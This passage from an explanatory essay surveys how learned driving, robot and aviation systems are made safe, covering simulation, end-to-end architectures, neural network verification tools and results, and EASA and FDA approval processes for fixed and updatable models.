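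The companies also report success without any fine-tuning. In Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), one model drives in 90 cities on three continents. Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of them, or about 13 cities, and only sparse data from another 47%. A 2026 funding release on the website of the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, puts the total at more than 500 cities. Elluswamy says Tesla first shipped its software to China with "literally zero China data", and he shows the software reversing a car a long way down a mountain road to let another car pass. These results are impressive support for the coverage view, but they are weaker than they may sound because Wayve's cars had human supervisors and Elluswamy acknowledged that he was showing mostly successes.

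Developers use simulation for rare events. According to a Wayve release in Automotive World, the US has about one crash per 535,000 miles, and 0.064% of crashes involve a tree. That is one tree crash in about 840 million miles, so a fleet driving a million miles a week would take about 16 years to record an example.

Tesla's simulator is a second network $W$, trained on the same recordings as the driving network $\pi$. The driving network chooses an action from the current scene $s_t$, and the simulator generates the camera images that would follow:

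$$a_t = \pi(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = W(s_t, a_t)$$

Repeating the two steps produces a drive that never took place. An older version of Tesla's software once passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the human driver took over. Tesla's engineers reran the scene with newer software, which left more room. They can also add a car that suddenly cuts in. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that a plain recording wouldn't work for this because the other traffic wouldn't react to the car. Waymo also uses its simulator for reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes the car's actions, so its network can learn from collisions that no human driver demonstrated.

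Engineers can trust simulated results only to the extent that the simulator behaves like the real world. Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's claim that early tests in its simulator, GAIA-3, closely match results on the road. But a simulator that learned from road recordings may be wrong about mud and undergrowth, where the driving network is also weak. Kendall says synthetic data recombine and magnify real data but do not replace them.

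### Three driving systems

Tesla's design is the closest of the three to a single network. It takes in video, maps, navigation and the car's own motion, and outputs steering and acceleration. Two chips with separate power supplies each run a copy, and the copies check each other. This protects against a failed chip, but identical copies would share any mistake learned in training. The network also outputs information such as detected vehicles, road edges and descriptions in words, which engineers use for debugging. Elluswamy calls these outputs reasoning traces and says they let Tesla make guarantees about rare situations. If the car drives towards a closed road, the traces may show whether it detected the closure. But they come from the same network, and a correct description of the road doesn't prove that the car will act on it.

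Wayve must fit its system to many carmakers' vehicles, some with only cameras and some with radar and lidar (a laser scanner). It trains one large base model on data from all of them, then specialises it for each vehicle. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that the base model accounts for over 99% of the cost and effort. The system doesn't need high-definition maps, which helps it move to new cities quickly.

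Waymo's design combines modular and end-to-end approaches. It once used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, an arrangement Waymo now describes as "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. It has replaced them with fewer, larger models. One encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, while a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes. A decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the car. During training, errors flow back through all these parts, as in an end-to-end system. The largest versions of the models are too slow to run on board, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them and uses those in the car.

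But the parts exchange explicit lists of objects and road features as well as unlabelled numbers, and a separate validation layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo calls this layer non-negotiable and says it applies hard limits based on physics and traffic law. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios points out that strict standards would also favour Waymo, which has the longest record.

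The validation layer resembles the runtime assurance in the previous section, but Waymo says it is AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is more than a small program that an engineer can read through. It also may not be fully independent of the driving model. According to Waymo, the learned model's object lists make onboard validation possible, and the decoder that proposes the path also supplies signals for checking it. If the layer relied on these alone, it would miss any pedestrian the model had left off the list. Still, Waymo's engineers can state a limit outside the driving model and change it without retraining. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that people exaggerate the contrast between the companies. This seems right for the learned parts, but the companies differ more over whether to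 add a separate check on the result.

### Robots that take instructions

Robotics has its own version of the broad-data approach in vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and output movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe the usual recipe. Developers start with a model that has learned from images and text on the internet, then fine-tune it on demonstrations in which people operate robots. Training adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated actions $a_t$ more probable, given the observations so far $o_{\le t}$ and the instruction $l$:

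$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)\right]$$

OpenVLA is an open model of this kind with seven billion weights. A visual encoder converts the camera image into vectors, a language model processes them along with the instruction, and a decoder produces the action. OpenVLA generates actions as a language model generates words, an idea Google's RT-2 introduced. For example, if engineers divide a 10 cm range of hand movement into 256 steps, each step of about 0.4 mm becomes one "word". Generating these one after another takes time, so some newer models, such as π0, output continuous movements. OpenVLA learned from a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot.

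None of its three components checks an action before the robot carries it out. Li and colleagues discuss runtime monitors and physical fail-safes as separate defences, so a developer who wants a mixture like Waymo's has to add them.

Such a model would give the supply robot an input for its mission, which it lacked before. The owners could tell it to walk with the group and hang back when somebody is tired, without retraining it. Internet data would help it interpret "tired". But the instruction is one more input to the same network, and it affects the robot's movements only as far as training linked such words to behaviour. Telling the robot never to come within two metres of anyone might make it keep that distance nearly always, but the instruction wouldn't be a safety constraint like the speed cap or the braking filter.

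### What the developers claim about safety

The safety claim is that caution emerges from training and that measured outcomes show whether that caution is sufficient. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve's cars slow down in fog and edge forward at blind turns until they can see, and he calls this emergent behaviour. Elluswamy says that over 10 billion miles, driving with Tesla's software has been twice as safe as driving manually with the car's active safety features on.

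Neither part guarantees anything about a particular situation, whereas runtime assurance does as long as its assumptions hold. A crash rate is an average over the miles people happened to drive. Tesla's average also depends on when owners choose to use the software and, because most have to supervise it, on how often they correct it.

Stump complains that nobody knows where a network's constraints come from, but Kendall thinks nobody should expect to know. He thinks it naive to want an intelligent machine in which an engineer can point to the one line of code that caused an outcome. He also thinks that combining rules with a learned system often gives "the worst of both worlds". But he says Wayve can't just add data and hope the errors disappear. It also needs an architecture that is both end-to-end and functionally safe, and a safety case based on how the car behaves.

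A car company can at least collect evidence about behaviour on a huge scale. Teslarati reports that Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. The supply robot has no fleet, but suppose it accompanies walkers through the forest for 1,000 hours and injures nobody. If the true injury rate were $p$ per hour, the chance of no injuries would be about $e^{-1000p}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds 0.003. The trial therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates worse than about one injury in 330 hours, and only for forests and walkers like those in the trial.

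## Proving properties of the network itself

Even 1,000 hours in the forest would test the supply robot on only a tiny share of the images its camera could record there. Formal verification covers whole regions of inputs instead of samples. Engineers choose a region $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the network $f$ always stays within them:

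$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

If the property is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, which is an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. It may also run out of time without an answer.

The verifier calculates bounds on the network's output to try to prove that all the weights together satisfy a safety constraint, so nobody has to trace the constraint to particular weights.

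### A proof small enough to do by hand

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the simple function between layers. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A very small network might have one input, two ReLUs and one output:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-x)$$

Suppose $y$ is a robot's speed in metres per second and $x$ is a sensor reading that lies between 0 and 1 on roads. Engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.2 m/s on roads.

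The simplest method, interval bounds, passes a range through the network instead of a single number. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $2x-1$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs at most 1. $0.5-x$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the second ReLU outputs at most 0.5. Adding these gives $y \le 1.5$, which is too loose because the first ReLU reaches its maximum at $x = 1$ and the second at $x = 0$, so no single reading produces both.

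Splitting the range at $x = 0.5$ solves this. In the lower half, the first ReLU outputs zero and the second at most 0.5. In the upper half, the second outputs zero and the first at most 1. So $y$ is at most 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, which proves the property.

A method called linear bound propagation gets there without splitting. It bounds each ReLU with a straight line in $x$ instead of a fixed number:

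$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) \le x, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-x) \le 0.5 - 0.5x$$

Both lines are valid for $x$ between 0 and 1. Their sum is $0.5 + 0.5x$, which is at most 1. The lines become looser in a network with many layers, so verifiers often combine the two methods, splitting the problem wherever the lines are too loose to give an answer.

Now the robot goes into the forest, where the reading can reach 1.5. At that reading, the network outputs a speed of 2 m/s. The weights haven't changed and the old proof is still correct, but it covers only readings up to 1. The limit happens to hold up to a reading of 1.1 and fails beyond that.

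The proof doesn't carry over to the new context, but unlike road tests, it depends on a range that the engineers know exactly. So they know before the first forest drive that they have to check readings above 1. For this one property, they have the list of assumptions that a trained network normally lacks.

### Aircraft that must avoid each other

The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, and a few other quantities, to recommend a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or to report that the aircraft is "clear of conflict". Its developers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about fitting it into the memory of certified avionics. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less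 than 3 MB.

Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but tests can't rule out a bad recommendation in an encounter they didn't cover. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of the networks instead. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each ReLU can be on or off, so trying every combination could mean checking up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$.

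Their verifier, also called Reluplex, avoids most of these cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and then repairs the violations one by one. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after five repairs have failed to resolve its violation. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

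Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Two of them require that the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the other aircraft is directly ahead, and both held in all 42 networks they tested. In one network, they proved that a nearby intruder approaching from the left always leads to a strong right turn. They proved another property, concerning a distant and much slower intruder, for 41 networks, which took about four and a half days of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

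One requirement was that the networks should never rank "clear of conflict" as the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. The verifier gave an answer for 36 networks and found that 35 of them broke this requirement. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. People had to judge whether the requirement was right, since the verifier could only check whether the networks met it.

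Katz and colleagues also warn that Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed. They added checks on the rounding error, which increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee them.

### Checking a network against a whole table

The ten properties cover only part of what the table prescribes, so a network could satisfy all of them and still give the wrong advice in other encounters. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2026) describes a way to make a network agree with the table at every entry.

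A Safety Net combines a neural network with a small table of corrections to reproduce a larger table of advice for aircraft. Engineers train the network on the entire original table, compare its advice with the table's at every grid point, and store the correct advice wherever the two differ. In operation, the system rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest grid point and returns the stored correction if there is one, or the network's advice if there isn't. The combination therefore matches the original table at every grid point. Engineers train and test the network on the same data because they want it to memorise the table, whereas they would usually hold some data back to see whether it generalises.

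Researchers built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source systems based on early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. One system gives turning advice, and the other gives instructions to climb or descend.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
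| Corrections stored | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X would need with lookup tables alone. A current flight management computer has about 512 MB of memory, which is enough for both Safety Nets but not for the tables.

This comparison overstates the savings, because the 4 GiB figure is for a larger system than the two they compressed. Since a Safety Net returns only the best advice at the nearest grid point, a plain list with one byte per point would do the same job. The list would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the Safety Nets take now. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the corrections more compactly would cut the vertical system to about 20 MiB, smaller than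 the list. The method's value depends on how well it scales, and they caution that a Safety Net for the full system would be considerably larger. The full horizontal specification has about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in the study.

Much of this difference comes from speed. The simplified horizontal system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, whereas the standards cover speeds from zero to about 1,000. The guarantee therefore does not cover encounters with faster aircraft.

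The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. The horizontal grid has a direction every nine degrees, and its points are up to 8,000 feet apart at the longest distances. Between grid points, the system gives the advice for the nearest one, whereas the original tables blend the values of several neighbouring points. An earlier Safety Net, which Christensen and colleagues also describe, proved agreement across 304,000 continuous boxes with no gaps between them, but it covered only one pair of speeds and encounters with no time left before the closest approach.

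Within these limits, the study shows that a complete specification lets engineers update and recheck the system when the context changes. Suppose the owners of a drone that turns slowly want to use the system. Engineers can put the slower turn into their model of the encounter, recompute the table, and check every grid point again, without working out what the old network learned. They could even keep that network and expand the table of corrections to cover any advice that is now wrong. Retraining would take several days on one workstation. The recomputed table may still be a poor guide if the model of the encounter is wrong, but engineers can inspect and correct that model.

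### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools from 11 teams. The organisers ran the tools on 3,618 problems, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

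The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bound propagation and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, about 94%. It and two other tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, although some had originally taken days. Its results on other problem sets were more mixed.

| Problem set | Property to prove | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
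|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Correct advice in stated encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | Same label after small pixel changes | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Same label after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
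| Simplified object detector | Object still detected after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |

The large image classifier has 138 million weights, more than any other network in the competition. The transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models, have fewer than 80,000 weights each, yet 77 of the problems involving them went unsolved. So size isn't the only obstacle, and transformers also contain more kinds of nonlinear function than a ReLU network, which are harder to bound tightly. OpenVLA, the robot model from the previous section, has about 50 times as many weights as the large classifier and is also built around a transformer.

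No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties, and α,β-CROWN found image changes that violate 36 of them. Two of the three networks correctly classify over 95% of ordinary German signs, so a network can be accurate on average and still give wrong answers for images close to most of those it classifies correctly.

The shares in the table aren't typical of all networks, because the people who propose problems often leave out easy ones. α,β-CROWN had earlier timed out on only 5% of a full set of 60,000 problems for the classifiers trained to be provable. But that training makes the networks less accurate. One of them correctly labels 57% of a standard set of small images, and the verifier can prove the label stable for only 35%.

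Engineers also need to know whether they can trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues report that NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, received 94 penalties for wrong or unsupported answers, while the winner received one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other tool, but it received penalties on other problem sets. The transformer set also contains almost no false properties, so it offers few chances to catch a tool that claims to have proved something false. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties in the main track, although its developers wrote it in two months, mostly with an AI coding tool. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output each proof in a form that another program can check, which would make it much less important who or what wrote the verifier.

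### No formula for a pedestrian

The image problems in the competition all start from a picture that somebody has already labelled. If $x_0$ is that picture and $x'$ a changed version, the usual property is:

$$\|x' - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{label}(x') = \mathrm{label}(x_0)$$

The network's label must stay the same if no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. For the vision transformers, $\varepsilon$ is one step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Their images contain 3,072 values, each of which can stay the same or move one step up or down. One proof therefore covers up to $3^{3072}$ digital images, or more than $10^{1465}$. That is too many to test individually, even though a person could hardly tell any of them from the original.

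Other properties are more physical but just as narrow. In one set of 100 properties, a camera moves slightly indoors, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of them. The movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The vibration that disturbed RoMan's camera probably moved it much further, and driving from a road into a forest changes the entire image.

The supply robot's engineers want to prove a much broader property, that the network detects the person in every image that shows one within 10 m. A verifier would need a mathematical definition of all such images, which the engineers can't write, just as they can't list every way a runway may look. If they had a precise rule for telling which images show a person, the robot could use that rule instead of the network.

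This problem doesn't arise for ACAS Xu, because its inputs are a few numbers with known ranges and a table gives the right answer for each combination on the grid. The perception network takes thousands of pixel values as input, and the right answer depends on what was in front of the camera.

Engineers can still collect labelled pictures and prove that the network is stable around each one. These proofs cover small disturbances such as sensor noise. When the robot moves to the forest, the proofs around the road pictures remain true, but the camera no longer records anything like those pictures. The engineers would have to photograph people among trees and repeat the proofs on the new pictures. They would also face the same statistical question as in testing, namely whether the new pictures represent the forest well enough.

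The wrong property can also be easier to prove than the right one. For example, a network that never reported a pedestrian would be perfectly stable under small pixel changes. A proof of stability is therefore useful only with evidence that the network is right about the original images.

### How verifiers respond to change

Engineers can reuse old proofs when conditions change. In the small example, they had already covered readings from 0 to 1, so for the forest they only needed to check readings from 1 to 1.5. They can also reuse work after retraining. Suppose new training data change the first weight from 2 to 2.1. The verifier can reuse the split at 0.5 instead of searching for a good one. With that split, the speed is at most 0.55 m/s in the lower half and 1.1 m/s in the upper half, so the limit of 1.2 m/s still holds. If the weight rises to 2.3, the speed reaches 1.3 m/s and the property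 fails.

This kind of incremental re-verification works best when the changes are small, and some tools support it in part. NNV, which finished fifth, can analyse what happens when a network's weights shift within a given range. The competition's new format for writing properties also allows a property to refer to several networks, so engineers could use a verifier to try to prove that a retrained network stays close to the old one on roads. But retraining on forest footage may change every weight a great deal, which may leave little of the old proof reusable. Reusing a proof also saves only computing time, and engineers would still need a definition of a pedestrian.

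Verifiers can better handle the missing definition by stating the property for the whole control loop. The robot's owners ultimately care about a distance in metres, which they can specify. A verifier can combine the network with a model of how the robot moves and check that the distance stays safe over time. Ladner and colleagues mention a tool, CORA, that does this for examples such as a car keeping a safe distance.

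One problem set in the competition covers all states within stated limits, with no time horizon. It uses a second network that gives every state a score, much like the function $h$ in a safety filter. The verifier has to prove that every state with an acceptable score meets the safety constraint, and that the system can't move from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one. The best tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and disproving six. These systems are small, with states described by two to six numbers, and the proofs depend on an accurate model of their motion.

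Most such loops start from positions and speeds and leave out the camera. To include it, researchers put an image generator in front of the network. The generator is another trained network that turns a few numbers into a picture the camera might record. In a problem set about a taxiing aircraft, these numbers are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two values representing changes in the surroundings. The verifier then works with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and has to prove that the steering network's output stays close to that of a simpler model. Nine tools settled all 60 problems, proving 59 of them.

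A similar set tests something close to a perception contract. The generator produces images of a vehicle at a given distance, and the verifier has to prove that a second network estimates this distance within a fixed tolerance. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties, disproved 12 and left one unsolved. For the disproved properties, engineers can look at the counterexample images to see where the estimate goes wrong.

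Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. Like a learned simulator, the generator may misrepresent the forest, for example by leaving out the undergrowth that hides a person. Engineers can now ask whether the generator is accurate instead of what a pedestrian looks like. This question is more precise, but answering it still requires evidence from the real forest.

Proof is much more promising for learned components that work with a few physical quantities. Suppose the supply robot had a small learned planner that took in each person's distance and speed and set the robot's speed. Engineers could try to prove that, for every combination of inputs the planner can receive, it never sets a speed above walking pace when someone is within two metres. The proof would still hold when the robot moved from a road to a forest, because two metres is the same distance in both,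 provided that the perception network still detected the people.

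## Approving a fixed system for a bounded domain

A network that reliably detects people on dry roads in daylight may be good enough to approve for those conditions, regardless of how it would perform in a forest. Aviation regulators start from this idea. The developer freezes the trained network, specifies the conditions in which it may operate, and collects evidence for those conditions only. If someone later wants to retrain the network or use it elsewhere, the authority has to decide again whether to approve it.

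Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, proposes a detailed method for approving fixed systems. The method, called learning assurance, replaces line-by-line traceability for a trained component with evidence about data, training and testing. EASA won't accept a system that can learn in operation, and developers must confirm that theirs cannot.

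### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs up through tests of the code, the parts and finally the whole system. EASA's diagram for a trained component is a W. In the first V, engineers train and verify a model. In the second, they turn the model into the software and hardware that will fly, and verify those too.

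If the component reads the signs beside a taxiway, engineers begin with what the aircraft needs, such as recognising a holding-position sign from 50 metres away. They assign this requirement to the network and the ordinary software around it, and add requirements for detecting inputs unlike the training data and recording what happens in operation. They also set requirements for the data, covering where each image came from, how accurate the labels must be, and how separate the test images must be from the rest.

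Next, they collect images that match the operational design domain (ODD), label and clean them, and split them into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between candidate models, and they keep the test set for the end. EASA wants a record that traces every dataset back to its source, including each cleaning step.

Before training, the engineers write down the network's architecture, the loss function, how they will set the initial weights, and the performance they expect. Afterwards, they keep the training curves and show that they can reproduce the result.

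Engineers then run the trained model on the test set and check it against each requirement. They alter the inputs slightly to check that the output stays stable across the whole ODD, and they try hard cases such as snow, fog and images from outside the domain. If the model fails, they change the data or the training. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set. Once engineers have corrected a model by studying the signs it misread, testing it on the same images no longer shows how it handles unfamiliar ones, so they may have to collect new images.

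The second dip starts with implementation. An aircraft's computer may be too small for the model, so engineers may delete weights that matter little or round weights to fewer digits. Either change can alter the output, so EASA asks for an assessment of the effect, and the engineers rerun the test set on the version that will fly. Finally, they integrate the component with the camera, the cockpit display and the brakes, following conventional aviation processes. If they discover a new requirement along the way, such as a limit on how much the camera may vibrate, they pass it to the safety assessment for the larger system.

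### From the test set to operation

EASA also asks developers to put a number on how far performance in operation may differ from performance in development. If $E_{\text{in}}$ is the model's error rate on the training data and $E_{\text{out}}$ its error rate in operation, the developer has to find a gap $\varepsilon$ and a small probability $\delta$ for which

$$P\big(|E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}}| < \varepsilon\big) > 1 - \delta$$

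One classical result calculates the gap from the number of training examples $n$ and the VC dimension $d$, which measures how complicated a pattern that type of model can fit:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

With a VC dimension of one million and a million training images, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.83. Under this formula, a network that made no errors in training could still be wrong 83% of the time in use. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would require about 124 billion images. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

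Developers can instead use a large separate test set and a bound that doesn't depend on the model's complexity. With 100,000 independent test images, a standard bound of this kind gives 95% confidence that the error rate in operation is at most 0.4 percentage points above the measured rate. Video frames from one afternoon's taxiing would not be independent, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. The bound is useful, but like other statistical guarantees it may not hold under distribution shift, so the argument depends on how well engineers have described the domain and matched their data to it.

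### Writing the domain and checking the data

EASA separates the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the trained component and asks engineers to link the two parameter by parameter. Part of the two descriptions for the supply robot on its road might look like this.

| Parameter | Operational domain of the robot | ODD of the person-detecting network |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day and night | Daylight |
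| Rain | None to heavy | None to light |
| Speed | Up to 5 m/s | Up to 5 m/s, or 3 m/s in rain |
| Ground | Paved | Paved |
| Image blur from vibration | Not listed | Up to 2 pixels |

The ODD can be narrower than the robot's domain. Here it covers a smaller range of light conditions, so another component, such as a laser scanner, has to find people at night. One range can also depend on another, as the speed range here depends on rain. The ODD also includes sensor properties that nobody would list for the robot as a whole.

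EASA wants experts to review the parameters and ranges, but the experts can easily miss something. This table has no entry for kerbs, so a paved car park without kerbs would lie inside the ODD even if the network relied on them as a cue to slow down.

EASA does not prescribe a method for writing these descriptions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* offers a tabular language and a sequence of steps. When tried on a collision-avoidance system, this method produced a more detailed ODD than others had written for the same use.

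Once the ODD is written, engineers check whether the dataset is complete. One method EASA describes is to divide each parameter's range into bands, so that the domain becomes a grid of boxes, and count the examples in each box. Suppose the supply robot's engineers use five bands for light, four for rain, five for speed, ten for the distance to the nearest person and four for the type of paving. That makes 4,000 boxes, and a million images would average 250 per box. If a box for heavy shadow, light rain and a person at 3 m is empty, the engineers know what to record next. But if they add five more parameters with five bands each, they have 12.5 million boxes, and the same million images would leave at least 11.5 million of them empty.

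They also check whether the data are representative, meaning that conditions appear in the right proportions. For conditions such as brightness or time of day, a standard statistical test can compare the dataset with the expected distribution. Images are much harder to check, and EASA notes that nobody can codify every possible background. The research project it commissioned on these methods found that judging completeness takes several tools and extensive expert work in each case.

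The frequency of each operating condition matters because the safety requirement is often a failure rate. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* uses the example of a runway detector that may fail at most once in 10,000 approaches, over the whole operational design domain (ODD). Engineers relying on tests alone would need about 30,000 approaches without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. Suppose 1% of approaches take place in snow and the detector fails on one in 200 of those. Failures in snow then account for only half of the permitted rate, so the detector can still pass. If an airline takes the aircraft to an airport where half of the approaches are in snow, the failure rate there is at least 25 times the limit, although every approach is still within the ODD. The ODD therefore has to state how often each condition occurs as well as the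 permitted ranges.

The detector's developers also narrowed the domain in an unusual way, by training on every runway where the aircraft will land. They call this "healthy overfitting". The detector is more likely to perform well on those runways, but any new runway falls outside the approved domain.

### Deriving the domain from recordings

Experts struggle to write an ODD when its parameters depend on each other in ways that nobody fully understands. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving it from recordings instead. Each recorded situation $x_i$ becomes a point whose coordinates are quantities such as speed and distance. A bell-shaped function around the point gives a score of 1 at the point itself and less further away:

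$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(x_k - x_{ik})^2}{s_{ik}^2}\right)$$

The width $s_{ik}$ depends on how close the nearest other recording is, so a point in a well-explored region has a wider bell than an isolated one. The program then combines the scores from all $N$ points:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big)$$

If a new situation scores 0.6 from one recording and 0.5 from another, its total is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The situation counts as inside the domain if its total reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers hold back some recordings and decide what share of similar situations they are willing to exclude wrongly, for example 10%. They can also supply situations that must stay outside the domain, and the program then shrinks the most influential bells until all of those situations score below a chosen limit.

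Christensen and colleagues tested the method on the two simplified collision-avoidance systems from the Safety Nets study, whose true domains are known. More than 99% of the situations it accepted were inside the true domain. But at the 10% setting it recognised only 59% of the true domain's test situations for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. The method therefore erred mostly on the side of caution, by rejecting situations that were inside the domain.

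In another test, the researchers cut a region out of the vertical domain and treated it as forbidden. The tightest convex shape around the remaining recordings wrongly included 55% of the test points from that region. The new method included 4%, or about 0.6% when it was given examples of what to exclude.

The method finds where data are dense, not where the system is safe. If drivers often took the supply robot too fast over wet leaves, the derived domain would include those conditions, but it would exclude a safe track that nobody had recorded. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the result as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case. They haven't tested the method on mislabelled data or on operating conditions that differ from those in development. Engineers still have to choose the coordinates, and if nobody records whether there is a kerb, a derived ODD will omit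 kerbs, just as a handwritten one might.

### The state of the rules in October 2026

EASA's process is guidance, and the binding rules are still being developed. According to a conference paper by EASA (2026), the agency published its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, drawn up in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). The comment period closed in March 2026. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

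EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and logic) and advanced automation, in which the human may supervise remotely or be absent.

The industry standard is also late. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee that identified the gaps in existing standards has been writing a new one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a publication target of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. The committee's work list, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

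The first edition will be narrow. The 2025 draft covers only supervised learning that stops before deployment, and developers can't use it for functions above Level C, the level for major but not hazardous failures. EASA's Issue 02 initially sets the same limit for supervised learning.

Published demonstrations mostly stop there too. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a network that detects and reads airport signs. An earlier version had met the objectives for Level D, and the researchers upgraded it to Level C with machine-learning assurance and protective changes to the surrounding architecture. This is a worked example of the process, not an approval by an authority. It also shows that the required level depends on the mission. The system can show signs to a pilot, or it can warn the crew or brake automatically when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission.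 If it helps to steer an autonomous aircraft, the required level can rise to B or A. A change of mission can therefore take the network beyond what the draft standard covers, even if it reads signs equally well. Christensen and colleagues reviewed earlier work for their Safety Nets study and found that researchers had shown compatibility with conventional assurance up to Level C for selected applications, and that standard methods are insufficient above that level.

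### What an approved system may change

If every change reopens the approval, developers have a reason to leave a known weakness in place. Suppose the supply robot's engineers find that the network sometimes misses people in yellow raincoats. They could retrain it with a few thousand new images, but that would reopen the approval, which covers only the old weights.

The US Food and Drug Administration deals with this problem for medical devices by approving some changes in advance. Under its December 2024 guidance, the maker of a device with AI software can submit a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker lists the modifications it expects to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can later make those modifications without a new submission. For example, a plan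 might let the maker of a scan-reading network retrain it for a new type of scanner, provided the network still finds at least 92% of tumours in a fresh test set.

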